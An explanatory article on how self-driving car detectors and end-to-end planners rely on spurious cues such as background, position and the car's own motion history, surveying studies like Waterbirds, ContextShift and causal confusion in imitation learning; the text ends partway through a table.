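# Why self-driving cars miss obstacles when their vision relies on the wrong cues

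## How does a self-driving car recognise objects, and when is a visual cue the wrong one?

A self-driving car recognises people and objects with software that has learned from examples. Engineers record street scenes, annotators mark the pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles in them, and a training program adjusts the millions of numbers inside a neural network until the network's output matches the marks. Nobody tells the network what a pedestrian looks like, so it uses whatever in the recordings helps it reproduce the marks, which may include the pedestrian's surroundings. Most people in street recordings stand on pavements or crossings, so pavement becomes a clue that a person is present. The clue fails when someone stands on a motorway beside a broken-down car, and if the software then misses that person, the car may not brake.

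Researchers can produce this kind of failure fairly easily in the laboratory, but its role in real crashes is much harder to establish. To understand the failure, it helps to know how a car uses the light reaching its sensors to decide when to brake.

### From a pedestrian to the brakes

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Technical University of Munich, divides driving software into sensing, perception, planning and control. The perception system turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions, classes and speeds. If a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car will cover that distance in just under three seconds.

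Depending on the car, up to three kinds of sensor detect her. A camera records the light she reflects, which gives colour and fine detail but no direct measurement of distance. A lidar sends out laser beams and builds a three-dimensional picture from their reflections. Unlike a camera, which depends on existing light, it supplies its own, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Radar sends out radio waves and measures speed directly, even in snow, fog and rain, according to the American robotaxi company Waymo (2021).

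The object detector runs next. It is a trained model that marks objects in an image and gives each a class and a confidence score. For the woman, it might produce a rectangle around her body, the class "pedestrian" and a score of 0.83. Engineers set a confidence threshold, say 0.5, and the software discards every rectangle that scores lower. If the woman's rectangle scored 0.45, the software would discard it. This would be a missed detection (a false negative), in which the output omits an object that is present. A false detection (a false positive) is the opposite error, in which the output includes an object that is not on the road. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false ones, and raising it does the reverse.

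A neural network's confidence score of 0.8 usually doesn't mean it has an 80% chance of being right. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch point out that these scores are a poor match for how often the network is right unless someone calibrates them, and that the calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data. The common scoring formula also assumes a fixed list of classes, so an object that belongs to none of them still receives a score for each.

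The car then has to combine what its sensors found. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges their results. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a racing car built this way, with separate camera, lidar and radar detections feeding one tracker. Other designs merge the sensor data before detecting any objects.

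Tracking links detections over time, so that the woman in one frame and the woman in the next count as one object. A common tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts where she should be next, compares that with the new detection and corrects its estimate. The filter also estimates her direction and, unless radar has already measured it, her speed. The tracker needs reasonably steady detections. Abrecht and colleagues note that a detector may report an object only sporadically over a short stretch of video, or with widely varying confidence, even though the images barely change, and that this causes problems for the tracker.

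Motion prediction uses her track, the road layout and the other traffic to estimate where she will go. Waymo says its system predicts many possible paths for each road user before choosing the car's trajectory, speed and lane. If a likely path crosses the car's, the planner chooses a trajectory that slows or stops the car, and the control software applies the brakes.

Each stage in this chain works on the output of the one before, so detection errors carry through to tracking and prediction, as Stratil and colleagues observe, and useful information about the scene is lost at each handover. If the woman is missing from the list the planner receives, even a good planner has nothing to brake for. Some developers avoid the handovers with an end-to-end planner, a model trained to go from sensor data to a driving path, usually by imitating recorded human driving. Stratil and colleagues name Wayve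 and NVIDIA as companies that do this. An end-to-end planner lacks the explicit list of objects, which is the easiest place to look for a missing pedestrian.

### Who is driving

How much a missed detection matters depends partly on whether a human is supposed to be watching. A driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and brakes while a human must supervise. An automated driving system does all the driving within its permitted conditions. Waymo (2026) announced fully autonomous operation with its sixth-generation system, which uses cameras, lidar and radar.

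The line between driver support and automated driving comes from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5 on its scale of 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver support. SAE International's one-page chart for the public, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), states that "You are driving" when driver support features are engaged, even with your feet off the pedals and your hands off the wheel. Level 3 counts as automated driving, but a human must still take over when the system requests it, and a pedestrian the system has missed will not trigger that request.

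Both kinds of system have an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which engineers designed them to operate. Most strange situations still fall within this domain. For example, a motorway system has motorways in its domain, and people occasionally stand on them. Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can specify such a domain down to individual scenes, let alone pixels, so any training set leaves gaps in its coverage.

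### Birds on the wrong background

A spurious cue is a feature that went with the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. Shortcut learning occurs when a model adopts such a cue because it is enough to score well on that data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it links the answer to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut exists once a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

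They also distinguish two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, such as the one between pedestrians and pavements. Others come from the way people gathered the data. If a company's test drivers happened to record most of their cyclists on sunny days, strong shadows would be correlated with cyclists only in that data set. More careful recording could remove that correlation, but even a perfectly representative sample of streets would show most pedestrians on pavements.

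In the classic demonstration, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest), and trained an ordinary image network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They put 95% of each kind in the training set on its matching background, which left 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. The network averaged 97.3% accuracy on new images, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where random guessing would give 50%.

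The same network had classified every training image correctly, including the waterbirds on land, but it still did badly on new images of the hardest combination. Steinmann and colleagues describe this as a known tendency of very large networks, which can memorise the examples that contradict a shortcut and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

The effect persists in newer work on the same data set, known as Waterbirds. With standard training, Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, measured accuracy of 93.6% overall and 74.9% on the worst combination of bird and background. (Their overall figure is not comparable with the earlier 97.3%, which Sagawa and colleagues weighted by the uneven proportions of the training set.) When they removed all the unusual pairings from training, accuracy on the worst combination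 fell to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This means that for many of those images the background influenced the result more than the bird did.

Roder and Schweighofer also tested large general-purpose models without training them on Waterbirds. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, scored 31.5% on the worst combination. Qwen3-VL, a recent model that handles images and language together, scored 70.6% on that combination and 86.5% overall, even though they instructed it to ignore the background. These figures are harder to interpret because a model not trained on the task may also make mistakes about which species count as waterbirds. Still, they suggest that broad training on very large image collections has not eliminated the problem.

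The backgrounds in Waterbirds are artificial, and the network only had to choose between two labels for a bird in a picture known to contain one, whereas a car's detector has to find the object first. Similar errors do occur with real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) show a commercial image tagger that correctly labelled a cow in a pasture but left "cow" out of its top five labels for two pictures of cows by the sea. The top five included "mammal" for one picture and no animal for the other. They also trained a classifier on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. Its error rate was 19% at the sites it had trained on and 41% at new sites with much the same animals.

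Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. As long as there is no shift, a model's shortcut can go unnoticed because the cue keeps working.

### Why training picks up the background

The standard training procedure minimises average loss. For each example it computes a loss, a number that is large when the model's answer is wrong, and it adjusts the model to reduce

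average loss = (1/n) × (loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n).

This formula does not depend on the reason for an answer. In the Waterbirds training set, a rule based only on the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%. Any adjustment that moves the network towards that rule greatly lowers the average, so the procedure keeps it.

A model may learn the background even when a rule based on the bird's shape would do just as well or better. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual explanation, which is that training favours a background feature when it is strongly correlated with the answer and easier to learn than the relevant feature. Researchers call this tendency towards simple patterns simplicity bias. Steinmann and colleagues add that if the relevant features are noisier than the spurious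 ones, the shortcut may be the better predictor on the data at hand. This could apply to driving, where a distant pedestrian at dusk may be a smudge a couple of dozen pixels tall, while the pavement under her is large, sharp and much the same in every picture.

Testing a network on images that resemble its training data does not reveal whether it has learned a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network scored well on new images with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. Tests on the original layout could not have distinguished the two rules, since both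 give the same answers there. Geirhos and colleagues also doubt that larger datasets alone would solve the problem, because large real-world datasets contain systematic regularities too.

Average loss also fails to measure how dangerous a car's mistakes are. Safety engineers commonly describe risk as exposure times severity, or how often something happens times how bad it is, and average loss reflects only exposure. Abrecht and colleagues note that standard loss functions give every example equal weight and treat all confusions alike, even though classifying a person as road is more dangerous than classifying a bus as a truck. Developers can add weights for severity or train on extra examples of dangerous cases, but someone first has to decide which cases are dangerous.

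### Two detectors and one average

The detector with the higher average can be the wrong choice. In an invented example, a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 95% in usual places and 5% in unusual ones. Detector A, which has come to depend on surroundings, finds 98% of the pedestrians in usual places and 60% of the rest. Detector B finds 95% of both groups. Detector A has the higher average, 96.1% compared with 95%, but it misses 200 of the 500 pedestrians in unusual places, while Detector B misses 25.

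| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual places (9,500 people) | 190 missed | 475 missed |
| Unusual places (500 people) | 200 missed | 25 missed |
| All 10,000 | 390 missed, 96.1% found | 500 missed, 95.0% found |

On the benchmark A wins by 1.1 percentage points. In unusual places it misses eight times as many people.

The ranking is right to put A first if every miss does equal harm and the test set matches the road, since A misses 110 fewer people. Both conditions are doubtful. The detectors' overall scores are equal when about 7.9% of pedestrians are in unusual places, and B scores higher above that share, so the order would reverse if the test set modestly underrepresented those pedestrians. Misses in unusual places may also do more harm, because drivers expect people near crossings and tend to go slower there, while a person on a fast road meets cars at full speed. If a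 miss in an unusual place counts more than about 1.6 times as much as a miss in a usual one, B is the better detector on the same test results.

Publishing the two rows separately would show all this clearly. This requires labelling the test pictures by place and, before testing starts, defining "unusual". Abrecht and colleagues argue more generally that average metrics can hide such weaknesses, especially when the test set consists mostly of ordinary cases.

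### Context is also evidence

A detector should not ignore everything outside the object's outline, because context, meaning everything in the scene except the object itself, helps it predict what is likely to be there. People use context too. Geirhos and colleagues cite findings that humans react faster to objects in expected surroundings, though their accuracy drops much less than a network's when the context is missing.

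Probability theory gives the correct way to combine the two sources of information. It works most simply in odds, where odds of 1 to 10 mean one case with a pedestrian for every ten without:

posterior odds = prior odds given the place × strength of the visual evidence.

The prior odds are the odds that a patch of the scene contains a person, judged only from the kind of place it is in. The strength of the evidence is the probability of the patch's appearance in such a place if a person is there, divided by its probability if no one is. Suppose the camera has caught a blurred upright shape that is 20 times as probable with a person there as without one.

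Near a crossing, the prior odds of a pedestrian might be 1 to 10. Seeing the blur multiplies those odds by 20, giving 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. On a fast road, the prior odds might be 1 to 1,000, so the same blur gives 1 to 50, or about 2%. With a cut-off at 50%, the software reports a pedestrian near the crossing and nothing on the fast road.

This reasoning is sound if the prior odds are right. On the fast road, about fifty of every fifty-one such blurs really are signposts, shadows or flapping tarpaulins, and a car that braked hard for each of them would endanger the traffic behind it. Context helps most when the visual evidence is weak because the object is far away, small or half hidden. It can also help when the image is clear but ambiguous. A photograph of a person on a billboard has the shape and colours of a real person, but the billboard's frame shows that it is a picture.

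The same arithmetic can also cause the system to miss a real person, for example when the prior is too coarse. Odds of 1 to 1,000 may be fair for fast roads in general but badly wrong near a stopped car with its hazard lights flashing. If the odds there were 1 to 20, the same blur would have a 50% chance of being a person. A system that has learned not to expect people on fast roads, and has seen few breakdowns in training, will still apply the general odds near the stopped car.

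The cut-off also matters. On a fast road, missing an object is worse than raising a false alarm, so it makes little sense to report only objects that are more likely than not to be there. A 2% chance of a person ahead may be good reason to ease off the accelerator, but the planner can't respond to that chance if the detector has already discarded the object.

As the car gets closer, strong evidence should outweigh context. At 30 metres the blur has become a figure with legs and a face, the evidence may be 10,000 to 1, and even on the fast road the posterior odds are 10 to 1, or 91%. But a detector that has learned a shortcut may respond only weakly to human shapes wherever the pavement is missing. A clearer view of the person then adds less than it should, and the score can stay under the threshold throughout the approach. Repeated looks do not necessarily help either. Three independent looks,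 each giving evidence of 20 to 1, would combine to 8,000 to 1, but successive video frames show nearly the same picture to the same network, so an error in one is likely to recur in the next.

Whether the pavement is a spurious cue depends on the question it is used to answer. Steinmann and colleagues make this point about the birds, whose habitat would be the relevant feature if the question were about habitat. Pavement is good evidence of how likely people are to be in a place, but not of whether the figure now standing on the tarmac is a person. A trained detector combines the two in one confidence score, and a score of 0.45 doesn't show how much of it came from the person and how much from the street.

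### Three faults that look alike

When a self-driving car fails to brake for a person, an observer can't tell from the outside what went wrong. Three faults are especially easy to confuse, and they need different fixes.

When a car misses an object because of a spurious cue, the sensor picture is usable and the training data contained plenty of objects of this kind, but the model relies on something absent from the scene. A tell-tale sign is that the model would have detected the same object, at the same size and in the same light, in ordinary surroundings. If the model relies on pavements to recognise pedestrians, training it on more pictures of pedestrians on pavements will not help, but pictures of pedestrians elsewhere might.

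When a sensor's view is blocked, the problem is physical. According to Waymo's account, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026), raindrops, road grime and ice hamper the cameras on conventional cars, and Waymo relies on cleaning systems, lidar and radar when a camera's view is limited. Cleaning the lens or adding a different kind of sensor would help in such cases, but moving the person to a pavement would not, because the information never reached the software.

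When an object class is absent from training, the problem is a gap in the examples. Abrecht and colleagues cite the electric scooter, which nobody foresaw when many detection data sets were put together. A detector trained on those data sets would generally label a scooter rider a pedestrian, even when the rider is in plain view on an ordinary street. A path prediction suited to someone walking will then be too slow for someone riding. The natural fix is to add examples of scooter riders with their own label.

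These faults can also combine. In the dark, a detector has less visual evidence of the object and relies more on context, so one that depends mildly on surroundings may work in daylight and fail at night. An ageing camera loses detail and also produces images unlike those in the training set. An investigator would therefore have to show three things before attributing a particular miss to shortcut learning: that the object was visible in the sensor data, that the training set included its class, and that changing the surroundings alone would have changed the result.

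## Do object detectors miss things that appear in unusual surroundings?

Yes, at least in edited photographs, and results from unedited photographs suggest the same. To test this, researchers cut an object out of a picture, paste it into a different scene and check whether the detector still finds it. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) ran this test on five detectors in *ContextShift*, and all five missed many more objects in the new scenes.

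### Swapping the scene behind an object

The objects came from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked 80 classes of object. For their main test, Zlotnikov and colleagues took 1,079 photographs, each with a single marked object from one of 30 classes, including people, bicycles, cars, buses and trucks. They pasted each object onto 30 backgrounds that contained no detectable objects. The backgrounds came from Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million pictures of 365 kinds of scene. Software softened the pasted edges and adjusted the object's brightness towards that of the new scene.

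The five detectors work in different ways, so a weakness they all share is unlikely to come from one particular design. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might hold an object and then classifies them. YOLO26M finds and classifies objects in one pass, which makes it fast. Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE use transformers, networks that can relate distant parts of an image to one another.

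The backgrounds ranged from very unlikely to very likely places for the object. To rank them, the researchers used a measure of association called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = log₂[P(object and scene) / (P(object) × P(scene))] ÷ −log₂ P(object and scene)

Each P is a share of all the pictures, and they estimated these shares by running a separate detector over Places365. The score is 0 if the object turns up in that kind of scene as often as it would by chance. It approaches 1 if the two always occur together and −1 if they never do.

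As an invented example, suppose that 2% of pictures contain a pizza and 1% show a pizzeria. If the two were unrelated, 0.02% of pictures would show a pizza in a pizzeria. If 0.8% do, the combination is 40 times as common as expected by chance, and the score is 5.3 ÷ 7.0, or about 0.76. The real scores for pizza were 0.87 in a pizzeria, about 0 in an indoor pub and −0.18 in a Zen garden.

Missed detections rose by 90% to 227% with the new backgrounds, while false detections fell. In a second version of the test, Zlotnikov and colleagues used all 4,952 COCO validation pictures that had marked objects. They kept each picture's objects together on the new background and scored detection of one object, chosen at random. Missed detections increased less in this version.

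| Detector | Misses, one object per picture | False detections, one object per picture | Misses, all objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | +27% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | +57% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | +72% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | +51% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | +24% |

These changes are relative to each detector's own results on the original pictures, so they depend on the starting point. A detector that used to miss 5 objects in 100 would miss about 16 after a 227% rise. Pictures with one object tend to be easy, so detectors start with few misses and the relative increase can be larger. In the second test, the objects also kept their neighbours, which can be cues too.

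The researchers chose backgrounds with nothing detectable in them, which left less for a detector to mistake for an object, so the fall in false detections is less reassuring than it seems.

Average precision, the usual summary score for a detector, helped to hide the misses because it combines missed and false detections over all confidence thresholds. In the one-object test, YOLO26M's misses more than doubled, but its average precision fell by only about 7%.

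### Objects with no box at all

Lowering the confidence threshold can bring back an object whose box scored too low, but it makes no difference if there is no box.

To tell the two cases apart, Zlotnikov and colleagues counted how many objects had a candidate box, meaning a box that scored at least 0.01 and shared with the object's true box at least half the area the two covered together. In the least compatible fifth of scenes, the share of objects with a candidate box fell by 22.5%, while the average confidence of the boxes fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 recovered some of the lost objects, but a substantial gap remained.

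Having the planner slow down for low-scoring boxes as well as high-scoring ones is a limited remedy for missed pedestrians, because the detector didn't produce even a low-scoring box for many of the objects in this test.

The 3.3% figure probably understates the loss of confidence, because it covers only objects that had a candidate box both before and after the swap. An object whose score dropped from 0.6 to 0.005 was counted as a lost box and excluded from the confidence average. The test therefore can't fully separate "no box" from "a box with almost no confidence", but a planner would receive no detection in either case.

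### How much of the damage comes from the pasting?

A pasted object can look wrong regardless of its surroundings, because its edges may be too sharp or the light may fall on it from the wrong side. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the test with five levels of blending, from a raw cut-and-paste to heavy smoothing. The size of the effect varied, but misses still rose in the less compatible scenes.

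They also ranked the backgrounds by a deliberately meaningless score, based on the spelling of the object's and the scene's names. Misses still rose by 40% to 126%, with no pattern along the ranking. This result is hard to interpret because two explanations fit it. Most backgrounds picked without regard to the object will suit it badly, so a detector that depends on context should do worse on them. A detector that has trouble with pasted objects would also do worse.

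A better clue comes from a separate test in which the researchers moved an object elsewhere in its own photograph and filled in the hole. This also involves cutting and pasting, but the scene stays the same. Misses of the moved object rose by 16% on average, ranging from almost no change for YOLO26M to 41% for Faster R-CNN. The test used different photographs, so its figures can't be subtracted directly from those in the table, but pasting alone seems unlikely to explain increases of 90% or more.

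Artificial backgrounds raised misses less than one might expect, by 13% on average for a plain colour and 32% for a blurry random texture. YOLO26M even missed slightly fewer objects against plain colour than in the original photographs. A plain background removes the familiar scene, which makes objects harder to detect, but it also makes their outlines stand out, which helps.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also count rotating and shrinking an object as changes of context, since both alter how it relates to the scene. Rotation raised misses of the altered object by 94% on average and shrinking by 106%. These results are weak evidence about surroundings, because a bus turned on its side looks different in any surroundings and a shrunken pedestrian has fewer pixels for a detector to use.

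### Photographs without any editing

Unedited photographs avoid the pasting problem. The researchers used a classifier to label the scene in each of the 4,952 COCO photographs, then gave every marked object an NPMI score, which measures how often the object and that scene occur together compared with chance. They sorted the roughly 36,000 objects by score into five equal groups. All five detectors did best on the middle group, where the object and the scene occur together about as often as chance predicts. They missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least compatible group than in the middle one.

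This is only a correlation, and objects in unlikely scenes may be harder to detect for other reasons. For example, a car seen through a kitchen window counts as an object in an unlikely place, but it's also small, partly hidden and behind glass. Ruling out these other reasons would require comparing objects of similar size and visibility across the groups.

Detectors missed objects more often in unlikely scenes in both the pasted and the unedited pictures. The pasting test changes the scene while keeping nearly the same object, but its pictures are artificial. The unedited pictures avoid that problem, but nobody controlled for other differences between the groups. Because the two sets of pictures have different flaws, dependence on surroundings explains the misses better than either set of flaws alone, though the size of that dependence is uncertain.

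### Why would a familiar scene make things worse?

Detectors did worse in the scenes where an object is most common than in moderately compatible scenes, which shouldn't happen if context simply added to the evidence for the object. In the unedited photographs, misses were 8% to 23% higher in the most compatible fifth than in the middle group. The pattern was similar in the pasting test, where the share of objects that had a candidate box fell 9.9% in the most compatible scenes but only 3.6% in the middle ones.

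Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that the detectors have learned narrow patterns for familiar scenes. If cars in training pictures of car parks nearly always have a certain size, lighting and arrangement, a car pasted in at the wrong scale may fit the pattern badly. A scene with no strong link to cars has no such pattern to break. The researchers compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training examples too closely.

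That explanation is plausible but untested, and there are simpler ones. The backgrounds in the pasting test contained no detectable objects, so a car park would have had no cars in it, which is itself unusual. In the unedited photographs, crowding may be the cause. Libraries are full of books and busy streets are full of people, many of them small or overlapping.

### Elephants, cats and missing cars

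In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. At some positions a leading detector of the time missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. The detector also made new mistakes on objects that the elephant did not touch. It no longer detected a cup and some books, and it changed the label of a chair to a couch.

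They measured these side effects in 29 pictures. At 21% of positions, the pasted object noticeably changed the detection of the other objects. When they counted only positions where it covered none of them, the share was 4.5%. They gave examples of the elephant itself going undetected, but no rate, and they acknowledged that the abrupt pasted edges might have played a part.

Rosenfeld and colleagues give another example of how the background can affect a label. A detector had labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. When they blanked everything outside the cat's box, the label stayed the same. When they also blanked the background inside the box, leaving only the cat's pixels, the label changed to "cat". When they put random noise outside the box, it changed again, to "dog". Because the box is rectangular, it always includes some background around the cat. Many detectors also use image features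 from well outside the box.

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, took the opposite approach and erased objects from pictures. They first tested a classifier that names the objects in a picture. For each object, they erased either the object itself or one of its neighbours, then compared the classifier's scores for that object. The score should always be lowest when the object itself is gone, but in 34% of cases it was higher than the score for at least one version that still contained the object. The classifier often failed to recognise keyboards, for instance, without a monitor nearby.

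In a similar test on segmentation, in which a model gives every pixel a label such as "road" or "pavement", erasing a car from a street picture could make the model mark a pavement where there was none. In unedited street pictures, the model scored 0.67 out of 1 on pavements when a car was present and 0.40 when there wasn't one. Part of that gap may reflect other differences, since streets without cars are often different kinds of street. The erasing test is better evidence because the rest of the picture stays the same.

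These experiments altered pictures without trying to fool a particular model, and an attacker who does try can do more damage. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) designed patches that made a YOLO detector miss a whole class of object without overlapping any object of that class. Ordinary streets don't contain such patches, but the attack shows that pixels outside an object can stop a detector from finding it.

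### White trucks and indoor dogs

Instead of losing an object, a model may find it and give it the wrong name. The cue responsible can even be part of the object, as colour is. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, trained detectors on pictures of buses and trucks in which they controlled how many of the trucks were white. They raised the white share from 75% to 90% in steps. Accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2% in tests with the same colour bias. On the original test pictures, which did not have the added bias, average precision for trucks fell by 21%. (They do not specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes.)

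As with the stars and moons, testing only on pictures with the same bias would have hidden the problem. A fleet operator could unintentionally create such a bias through its choice of paint.

Mistaking a bus for a truck may do little harm, since a car should avoid both. Mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian could matter more, for the same reason as with scooter riders. In *Automated Background Swapping*, Roder and Schweighofer also tested whether the setting can cause models to misname vehicles, using artificial images of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, motorway, rural and off-road settings. When they changed which vehicles appeared in which settings between training and testing, most of the standard methods they tried failed almost completely. As with Waterbirds, the models did not have to find the object first.

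In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) measured how often models misnamed an object separately from how often they missed it. They adapted the Waterbirds pictures for segmentation, then trained one set of models on balanced combinations of bird and background and another on pictures where the two matched 95% of the time. They tested both sets on equal numbers of each combination. The models with biased training still mostly found the bird but misnamed it more often. For one common network, the share of bird pixels labelled as the wrong kind of bird rose from 5.7% with balanced training to 12.6% with biased training, while the share labelled as background rose much less, from 2.6% to 4.0%.

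Results were less consistent for real photographs of cats and dogs, where the misleading cue was an indoor or outdoor setting. Wrong labels became more common in six of the eight combinations of network and training method and less common in the other two. Achara and colleagues also tested the models with the background covered in a flat colour. Models trained on the biased pairings still tended to mislabel animals more often than those trained on balanced ones, most clearly with the birds. This suggests that the biased training had also left the models worse at telling the animals themselves apart. If so, hiding a misleading background from a trained model would not fully correct its errors.

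These results probably differ from ContextShift's partly because the tasks differ. Achara and colleagues' models chose between two similar animals, one of which was in every picture. A detector that has 80 classes and may be shown a picture containing none of them can more easily report nothing. A driving system has to tell similar road users apart and also handle empty roads, so it could either mistake one road user for another or miss one entirely.

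### Tests on street scenes

Most of these experiments used everyday photographs, pictures of animals or artificial images. A car's detector is usually trained on road footage and may also receive video and lidar data, so the percentages from COCO should not be read as failure rates for cars.

In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to driving. They tested mainly open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever a text prompt describes instead of choosing from a fixed list. Their street scenes came from LostAndFound, a data set of small obstacles on roads, and NuImages, a set of pictures from car-mounted cameras.

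Changing only the wording of the prompt made a large difference to how many obstacles a detector called Grounding DINO missed. In the same 179 real pictures with one obstacle each, it missed 25 obstacles when the prompt was "object" and 61 when the prompt was "obstacle on the street".

Mütze and colleagues then used an image generator to make 2,000 versions of each chosen LostAndFound scene, each with an object at a different random position on the road. Misses clustered in particular parts of the road. A detector might nearly always miss an object in one spot but reliably find objects elsewhere in the same scene. The clusters still appeared when the team repeated the test on NuImages with a robot as the object every time, and location mattered more than the type of object. The blind spots also differed between scenes, detectors and prompts, so engineers could not simply map one bad region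 and avoid it.

This shows that detection depends on an object's position, which is only partly a matter of surroundings. Moving an object changes both the patch of road behind it and its place in the camera's view. The generated objects also covered the same area in pixels wherever they were, so an object far up the road would be implausibly large. Li and colleagues describe one way ordinary driving data could teach a model to rely on position. In Cityscapes, a widely used set of street pictures, vehicles are mostly near the centre of the image and pedestrians near the edges.

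There is little direct evidence on driving. Zlotnikov and colleagues say context dependence has been explored less systematically in object detection than in image classification. None of the experiments described here took a pedestrian or cyclist from road footage, changed only the surroundings and counted the misses. That experiment would test much more directly whether a car's detector misses a person on a motorway because of the surroundings.

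### Cyclists on the back of a van

Detectors can also make false detections despite the surroundings. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded* describes a camera image in which image-recognition software marked cyclists printed on the back of a van as real people. Researchers at Cognata, which makes driving simulators, found the case. It is a single example from a company with a product to sell, and the article gives no error rate and does not name the software.

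Like the person on the billboard, the printed cyclists looked real on their own. A human driver discounts them because they are flat, stay inside the van's outline and move with it. A detector trained to ignore surroundings might be better at finding a person on a motorway, but it could not use the van to tell that the cyclists are only pictures.

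## Do systems that learn to drive from examples also follow the wrong cues?

Systems that learn to drive from examples also follow the wrong cues. The best-documented one is the car's own recent motion, but there is also some evidence that planners respond to roadside objects irrelevant to the drive. An end-to-end planner outputs a driving path, not a list of objects, so a wrong cue may show up only in where the car goes, and the usual tests barely detect it.

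### Learning to drive by copying

The simplest way to train such a planner is behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning. Engineers record the car's sensor data at each moment and what the human driver did next. They then train a network to produce the driver's action or path from the sensor data.

Recordings of human driving show what the driver did but not why. When a driver brakes for a pedestrian, the recording also includes other details of the scene, such as the shop on the corner and the lights on the dashboard. Causal confusion occurs when a model trained to imitate the driver relies on something that accompanied the driver's action but did not cause it.

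*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, in which two imaginary networks are trained on the same drives. Network A receives a picture of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver presses the brake. Network B receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both reproduce the recorded driving well, but A drives worse on the road despite having more information. B brakes for pedestrians, while A doesn't, because it brakes only when the light is on and the light comes on only when the car brakes.

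Covering the dashboard would not solve the problem in a real car, because a planner that receives several video frames or the car's recent speeds can still infer whether the car was already braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

An invented example shows why copying the last action scores so well. Suppose a ten-minute drive contains 6,000 frames and the driver brakes 20 separate times. The rule "repeat the last action" is wrong only on the 40 frames where braking starts or stops, so it is 99.3% accurate, even though a car that followed it would never begin to brake.

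The brake light example is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also produced the effect in computer games and simulated control tasks. In one version of Pong, they drew the previous move on the screen as a small number. A network that could see the number predicted the expert's moves better than one that could not, on recordings neither had trained on, but scored fewer points when it played.

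Wang and colleagues ran a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A planner that received the car's past positions was better at predicting driving it had not been trained on than a planner that did not receive them. When the planners drove, the one with past positions averaged 6.49 collisions and 2.94 interventions, compared with 3.38 and 1.30 for the one without. The planner that predicted better therefore drove worse, although the results varied widely and the size of the gap is uncertain.

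It reversed because a human chose every action in the recordings. Once the planner drives, its own earlier outputs produce the motion history it receives next, so its mistakes become part of its later input and cause a distribution shift away from the recordings.

### Planning with blank cameras

Many published results for end-to-end planners come from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. In the standard test, the planner receives a recorded moment and outputs a path for the next three seconds. The main score, the L2 error, is the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's actual positions. A second score counts how often the planned path would hit another road user. The test is open-loop, which means that the recording continues unchanged whatever path the planner outputs.

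A planner can do well on this test without seeing the road. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), from Baidu, describes a small network that used no camera or lidar data, only information such as the car's past path and speed. Its average L2 error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used sensors, but those planners had lower collision rates.

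In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) also removed the car's past path from the inputs, because a human driver had produced it. Their network received only the car's speed, acceleration and heading, plus a command such as "turn left". They compared it with published planners, including VAD, and added a measure of how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road.

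| Planner | L2 error | Collisions | Crossed road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
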